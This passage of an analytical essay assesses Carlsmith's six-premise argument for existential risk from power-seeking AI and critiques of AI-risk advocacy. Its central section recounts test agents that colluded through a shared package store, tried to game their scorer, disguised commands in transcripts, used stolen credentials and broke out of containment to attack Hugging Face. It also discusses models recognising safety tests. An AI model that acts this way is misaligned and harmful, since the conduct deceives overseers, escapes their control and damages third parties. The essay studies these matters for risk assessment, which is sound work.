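The way people assign probabilities can also make the product too low. Someone who never gives any premise more than 90%, however obvious it is, will give a chain of six obvious premises 53% and a chain of twelve 28%. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and another that arises when premises are linked. Suppose, with invented figures, that making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, 20%. Considered separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct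 chance that all three are true is 26%, the average of 51.2% if it is hard and 0.8% if it is easy. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities can account for such links, but only if he fully imagined how learning that one premise was true would change his view of the next.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Eli compares this to Nate Soares's concern that the risk is more naturally seen as a set of alternative ways to fail. If safety required four achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of achieving all four would be only 41%. But this framing has the same weakness in reverse, because a long chain tends to lower the probability of its final outcome,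 whether that is catastrophe or safety.

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also restated his argument with three premises, then with each premise reversed, and got about the same answer every time. This is weak support, because he deliberately made the versions consistent, and he himself doubts that the exercise removed much bias. Giving the different versions to different people would be more informative. His other doubt, that very specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, lowers the estimate.

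### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

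OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. This task is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

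Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They could have submitted the flags for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI used no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat one, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions that the investigators could study, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the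 incident. They warn that its analysis may have been too lenient about deception and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Some commenters on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, concluded that it was not independent at all. That matters more for some findings than others. The attack embarrassed OpenAI, so the company had no obvious motive to invent it. Greenblatt (2026) also reports, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This reassuring finding calls for more caution, because both OpenAI's interests and the bias of the model that read the transcripts could have favoured it.

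### Capable systems and the reasons to build them

A non-specialist can check part of the first premise by using current AI systems or looking at what they produce. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing some tasks that would take people weeks. The two reports use different tasks and standards, so their results can't be combined into a rate of improvement. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of abilities that bring power, and in the experiments described earlier, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. These findings don't show that AI systems would outperform the best humans at running a war or a government, but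 the premise requires only some such abilities.

There is less evidence about strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed a narrower condition as a future development, in which some systems would know that they were AI systems and whether they were in training or in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Carlsmith's condition also requires a system to understand fairly accurately what gaining power would achieve. The Hugging Face agents planned for days and divided up the work, but they misjudged the scorer and were confident but wrong about when their machines would reset. They also searched Hugging Face for a connection to their own test programs and never found one.

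The incentives are easier to see. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. That shows demand for AI in general, but Carlsmith's main doubt about this premise is that collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks without any of them being an APS system. OpenAI's use of large numbers of agents, some running for days at a time, is stronger evidence because it suggests that at least one leading company wants systems that pursue long tasks by themselves. It doesn't show that anyone wants them to understand power, though Carlsmith thinks such understanding could emerge as a by-product of greater ability.

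### Whether safe systems are much harder to build

The engineering premise compares levels of difficulty, and a non-specialist can't tell from reading about an accident how hard it would have been to prevent. Carlsmith thought the premise was more likely false than true. Developers might remove most of the danger by training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, and ordinary tests might catch much of the rest. He answers that a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect.

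Carlsmith also said in advance what would count as early evidence of a problem: agents that lie to humans, break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources or manipulate their reward signals. Five years later, the Hugging Face agents broke out of containment, used stolen credentials and tried to manipulate their scorer. He could not have tailored his list to fit these events, so they support his view more than they would if he had only explained them afterwards. But they would also be likely if the problem were fairly easy to fix and OpenAI had not fixed it yet.

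The agents' motives fit his mechanism quite well. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, though the investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents apparently sought access because it would help them pass a test, which is how power-seeking begins in the argument. Nothing here suggests that they wanted power over people. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, so a simple drive for self-preservation doesn't explain what they did.

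The conditions were also unusual. Besides the impossible tasks, the models had reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One researcher also told METR that the models' training had included cooperation with other agents. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. But of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in, and METR says agents did so despite realising that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI's training was clearly not enough to prevent this behaviour under these conditions. To learn how much harder a safe system is to build, developers would have to try specific remedies and let outsiders measure whether the behaviour returned in more capable models.

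Such measurements become less useful once models can recognise a test. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one that can't recognise the test passes 30% of the time (the figures are invented). Passing then raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.50 to 0.76. If an unsafe model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, passing raises that probability only to 0.51.

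### Warnings and large-scale harm

The fourth premise sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and nothing in METR's report suggests harm on that scale. The premise also concerns deployed systems, whereas the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The attack is therefore not an instance of the premise, but it shows that an unreleased system can do harm outside the company that built it, which is one of the routes that Carlsmith's six premises omit.

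The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Calculating a failure rate from these reports would require knowing how many agents those companies ran.

Carlsmith quotes a 2020 objection to this part of the argument from Ben Garfinkel, who argued that if AI improves gradually, people should notice dangerous behaviour well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same alarming way. Carlsmith agrees that such warnings would help, and they are part of why he gave the premise a 35% chance of being false. But he replies that noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and points out that climate change is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the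 greenhouse effect in 1896. He adds that more capable systems may learn to avoid detection before anyone has solved the problem, and that less careful developers may carry on regardless.

The events of July were a small test of this dispute. On 4 July, agents' activity overloaded the package store and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and worked on the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' messages, and the next day it restarted experiments. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had set up new message boards, and on 11 July they had access to Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

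People noticed the problem, as Garfinkel expected, but their first remedy closed one route and left the behaviour intact, as Carlsmith feared. After the attack OpenAI went further and deactivated the main model. A few weeks at one company can't show how governments and a whole industry would respond over decades. One of the investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The transcripts support the first claim much better than the second, which depends on a forecast that future systems will hide such behaviour.

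### From harm to a permanent loss of control

The evidence for the fifth premise is mostly about separate abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds growing evidence of abilities that could undermine human control, but says that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so the statement should count as one judgment even though it appears in both.

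Carlsmith lists what a system might need to keep power against human opposition, including hacking, secrecy, coordination, computing power, money, human helpers, automated factories and weapons. The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence of hacking and coordination. It is weaker evidence of secrecy, because although agents made some transcripts show one command while they ran another, all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The attack is almost no evidence about the rest of the list, or about whether people could regain control from a system that resisted. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

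Carlsmith accepts that there is a large gap between seeking power and getting it. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to human organisations, especially if they have well-behaved AI systems of their own. That is partly why he thought humans would probably keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage. The Singapore document mentions two routes that need not involve such a contest. People might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI might gradually acquire economic, cultural and governmental influence. Whether either would lead to a permanent loss of control is as uncertain as the outcome of a contest.

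Whether losing control would be a catastrophe is a moral question that no experiment can settle, and a non-specialist can judge it about as well as an AI researcher can. One objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems might all come to see what is right and act on it. Carlsmith replies that a program designed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. This is a good reason not to rely on intelligence to make the systems moral, but it doesn't show that their goals would be bad. He also allows that AI systems may deserve moral concern and that sharing power with them may eventually be right, but he objects to humanity losing power without having chosen to.

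### The premises that still depend on judgment

Defenders of the argument can't establish these premises just by answering their critics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs and criticises three objections that are popular outside academic work. It does not attribute them to particular people, on the grounds that who put them forward is of little or no relevance. This keeps attention on the content, but no actual critic has to accept the reconstruction. If the replies succeed, they remove three reasons for doubt, but the premises still need support of their own.

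Direct evidence has reduced readers' reliance on Carlsmith most for the premises about capable systems and the incentives to build them. Readers can use the systems and look up the investments, though it remains partly in doubt whether the systems have strategic awareness. They no longer need his word that AI agents sometimes break out of containment and seek access that nobody gave them. They still depend on someone's judgment about how hard this is to prevent, whether it will cause enormous harm and whether people could recover. The last premise depends mainly on readers' own values.

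If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other figures from 2021, the product rises from 5% to 10%. This is not an updated estimate, because his 40% for the engineering premise took into account that researchers might have fifty years, and capable systems that arrive early leave less time for safety research. The third, fourth and fifth premises now matter most. Giving each of them 20% puts the risk at just under 1%, and giving each 80% puts it at 49%. A reader could hold either view and accept every fact in METR's report.

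## What the origins of AI-risk arguments are evidence of

A reader who wants a more definite estimate than METR's findings allow may ask what well-informed people think. Many of those who have studied the question longest belong to a few communities that share funders, websites and training programmes. Critics have emphasised this.

### The TESCREAL case

The best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of one of the movements they criticise. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to enhanced humans, life in space or superhuman machines. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible,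 and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper as an answer to why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their account of two waves of eugenics, the first based on controlling who had children and the second on new genetic technology. The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. He was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society and popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

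Most of their conclusions are about agendas and harms. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, that the resulting systems hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of safety helps companies evade accountability. Torres adds, in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, that believers could use the ideology to justify extreme measures. All this could be true whether or not AI threatens human survival, since a company can use talk of safety to evade accountability even if what it is building is dangerous.

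One of the paper's claims does bear on human survival. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, AGI is too undefined for anyone to test properly, unlike a system built for a specific use. If that is right, it is a reason to worry more. According to Brennan's reply to the paper, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

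Defenders of the AI-risk argument often call this kind of history a genetic fallacy. The charge applies to a reader who treats the paper as proof that the risk is imaginary, but not to most of what Gebru and Torres wrote. They can reply that they are describing current attitudes as well as their origins. Globaia, in its outline of the paper, also notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies accepts all of their views.

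Brennan objects that Torres treats the seven movements as one. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for the deaths of those AI could have saved. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. Both men expect AI to shape the future soon. But Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts, because anyone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it. Brennan is right that the size of the risk is a factual question, but how much a small risk should matter also depends on philosophy.

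Yudkowsky and Andreessen's shared intellectual ancestry might explain why both expect AI to become enormously powerful, but it can't explain why only Yudkowsky expects a catastrophe. The expectation they share is close to Carlsmith's first premise, and readers now have direct evidence about it. Huxley would have been a eugenicist in the 1950s whether or not people can control advanced AI in the 2030s, so his eugenics isn't evidence either way (it has a likelihood ratio of 1).

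A critic who wants to show that catastrophe is less likely than claimed has to dispute a premise. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) do this in *AI going rogue?* by reviewing the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. Readers can assess that criticism without knowing the intellectual history of either side.

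### Grants and profits

Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report, has paid for much of the research on AI risk. A funder who believes in a danger will pay people to study it, even if the belief is mistaken. If the funder would have commissioned fifty reports whether or not the danger was real, their existence is no evidence of danger, although any one of them may contain a good argument. It would be worse if the funder buried unwelcome results. Open Philanthropy didn't bury those of at least one study it funded, described below, in which half the participants put the risk at around 0.1%.

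The commercial interests of AI laboratories are harder to interpret. A chief executive who says that AI could end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. He may also hope for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But few industries advertise their products as potentially deadly, and frightening statements invite lawsuits, regulation and public hostility.

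The laboratories gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, whether they promise utopia or warn of disaster. DAIR's page mentions the promises of utopia and the seven trillion dollars that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted. But the laboratories usually gain from playing down how hard the systems are to control, since the obvious response to that difficulty would be to stop building them. So a laboratory's claims about capability should count for little as evidence for the first premise, but its admissions that control is difficult should count for rather more as evidence for the third. The exception is a company that sells itself as the only one careful enough to be trusted, because it can gain from emphasizing the difficulty.

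Critics of AI have interests too. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May says that we should discount hype from people who stand to profit from AI, but adds that academics and artists whose livelihoods it threatens may accept weak arguments against it. A novelist who calls AI useless and an investor who calls it godlike both have a motive. Readers can allow for these motives by checking what the systems do.

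### Yudkowsky's forecasts

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel examines the record of Yudkowsky, the person most associated with the argument. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel takes the risk seriously and recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but he thinks people should defer to Yudkowsky's estimate no more than they would to that of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject.

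Several of Yudkowsky's past predictions seem overconfident. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and he considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing a program that would improve its own code and soon transform the world, without needing much computing power. Progress has depended on vast amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

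The nanotechnology forecast is the most relevant because Yudkowsky predicted extinction from a new technology that turned out not to cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that he would predict disaster from 90% of the technologies that are that dangerous and 60% of those that are not. His prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raising a credence of 0.10 in disaster only to 0.14. Nobody has enough of his forecasts to estimate the real figures.

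Garfinkel warned readers that his examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* were cherry-picked. A commenter on the LessWrong copy asked why, in that case, he hadn't chosen them fairly. The complaint is reasonable, because a list of only a forecaster's failures can't show how often the forecaster is wrong. But readers can allow for the selection because Garfinkel told them about it. The list still shows that Yudkowsky has made bold forecasts that failed, which someone who had heard only about his successes would want to know.

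Other commenters thought that anyone who says original things will have a mixed record. They argued that cautious researchers have fewer failures partly because they made fewer predictions, and that Yudkowsky took AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Yudkowsky has also claimed that events supported his views more than Hanson's. One commenter considered him the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, but agreed that he is overconfident. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true.

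These positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Yudkowsky would have been a good choice for someone deciding what to read in 2004. But someone deciding today whether the risk is 5% or 99% needs a well-calibrated forecaster, and his record gives little reason to think he is one. His early success was also mostly in predicting that AI would matter, which tells us little about whether people will lose control of it.

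### Who stays to the end of the argument

Many people besides Yudkowsky have studied the argument and agree that the risk is serious. How strong their agreement is as evidence depends partly on how they came to study it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, who compares academics' suspicion of the field to suspicion of "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Rapid progress in AI could have caused that growth even if the technology turns out to be easy to control.

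*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length the economist Philip Trammell's explanation of how such a group could end up agreeing about a weak argument. In his account, someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, and listens to a first round of arguments. She leaves if she finds them weak; otherwise she raises her remaining objections and hears a second round, and so on. How convincing she finds each round depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

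In the following example, which uses invented figures, 1,000 people hear the first of five rounds, and each round persuades 70% of the people who hear it.

| Round | People who hear it | Persuaded | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

All 168 people who finish agree with the conclusion, but 832 of the original 1,000 would have rejected at least one round if they had heard all five. Believers can also truthfully say that most people who heard the reply to any given sceptic's objection found it convincing. This makes their position feel secure, but Trammell argues that it would feel just as secure if the conclusion were false.

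Suppose a sound argument would persuade 80% of listeners in each round, and the 70% in the table is the rate for an unsound one. With the sound argument, 328 of the 1,000 people would finish, and they would all agree too. Agreement among those who finish is therefore certain in both cases and has a likelihood ratio of 1. The proportion who finish is informative, because it is nearly twice as high for the sound argument. But movements seldom count the people who leave, so an observer usually can't tell whether 168 believers remain from 1,000 people who heard an unsound argument or from about 513 who heard a sound one.

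In the discussion of the post, the commenter Raemon said that he had held back from accepting the argument for years because he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. He changed his mind after reading critics, including Hanson, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Bad criticism can be evidence for a claim, as Noosphere89 accepted. However, someone who has reached the last round will usually think that the people who left early missed the point, and Trammell's model predicts this whether or not they did. Raemon's account would persuade an outsider more if he named the points, so that she could check the critics' replies.

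Another commenter, 1a3orn, took Trammell's argument further. If a movement's opening claims are implausible, most sceptics will leave at once, so its later claims will meet fewer informed objections. He compared this to email frauds that begin with an absurd story so that only gullible people reply, though a movement can have this effect without anyone intending it. Charlie Steiner pointed out that the result is much the same if people sample all the arguments and give up out of general frustration rather than over one particular step.

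The model fits the AI-risk argument only in part. In the model, anyone who rejects one step rejects the conclusion, but someone who doubts one of Carlsmith's premises may still expect a catastrophe by another route. The model would apply equally to a long argument that AI is safe. It also concerns only the value of other people's agreement, so it doesn't affect a reader who can check a premise herself.

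### Endorsers from outside the circle

Better evidence comes from people who reached the same conclusion outside these communities. The earliest did so before most of the communities existed. In a lecture in about 1951, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

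These warnings show that people could think of the danger without the TESCREAL movements. They are not independent of one another, because Good had worked with Turing during the war, or of the later argument, because Yudkowsky and others built on Good. None of the three writers had seen a machine with anything like the relevant abilities. An intelligent person could easily have had the same thought even if such machines turn out to be easy to control, so the early warnings are stronger evidence against the charge about the argument's ancestry than for the danger itself.

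Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they began to warn publicly about extreme risks in 2023. Hinton left Google so he could speak freely, and said that part of him regretted his life's work. People don't usually conclude that because it suits them. For the first premise, their endorsement probably meets Goldman's condition of being more likely if the claim is true, because they can judge the systems' abilities for themselves. It is less clear whether it meets the condition for the claim that safe systems are much harder to build. Others had spent years developing and publicising that argument before the two men spoke, so they may partly be repeating what they read.

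Citing only the worries of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would also be selective. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious award in computer science, with a third founder of the field, Yann LeCun, who has dismissed the danger.

The AI laboratory employees who signed a letter in July 2026 are independent in a different way. They may know about unreleased systems, and alarming the public could cost them money. But some people join a laboratory because they already worry about AI, often after attending the same training programmes, and people who sign one text have not each reached its conclusion separately. The number of signatures would be more informative if we also knew how many employees read the letter and declined to sign.

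### Forecasters who heard both sides

Trammell's problem would disappear if people chosen at random had to hear the whole argument. The closest thing so far is a pair of projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. In summer 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people discussed threats to humanity in several stages. They were a mix of experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events, usually over months or a few years. The organisers rewarded careful forecasts, explanations, persuasion and willingness to revise their views. The groups still finished far apart, with the median AI expert putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster putting it at 0.38%.

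The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive exchange in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read, debated and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

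| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, but the two groups' changes are similar in size when measured as likelihood ratios. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1 to 3 to 1 to 4, and the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

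Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, one of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

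The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI would almost certainly surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

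The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps as a guide to the future, while the concerned group gave them more weight. One reader of the results thought this might be special pleading unless the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side by default. A third accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that it is too weak.

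That last claim goes too far. Superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions, and they have since done badly on AI. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned reference entry, reports that a 2025 follow-up found they had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. The experts also underestimated progress. The superforecasters' error is a reason to trust them less about how fast AI will advance, but it doesn't test their view that people would keep control of it.

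The project also didn't remove the selection that worried Trammell. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the sceptics had probably already met the main arguments and rejected them. If both groups had taken those arguments into account before they started, hearing them again should have changed little, however good or bad the arguments were. The small convergence shows that 80 hours of discussion won't settle the question for people who have already made up their minds, but it doesn't show how the same discussion would affect a newcomer.

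The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views if they confirmed the theory. The attack on Hugging Face three years later was the kind of evidence they had asked for, though not the exact event in their question about METR. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.
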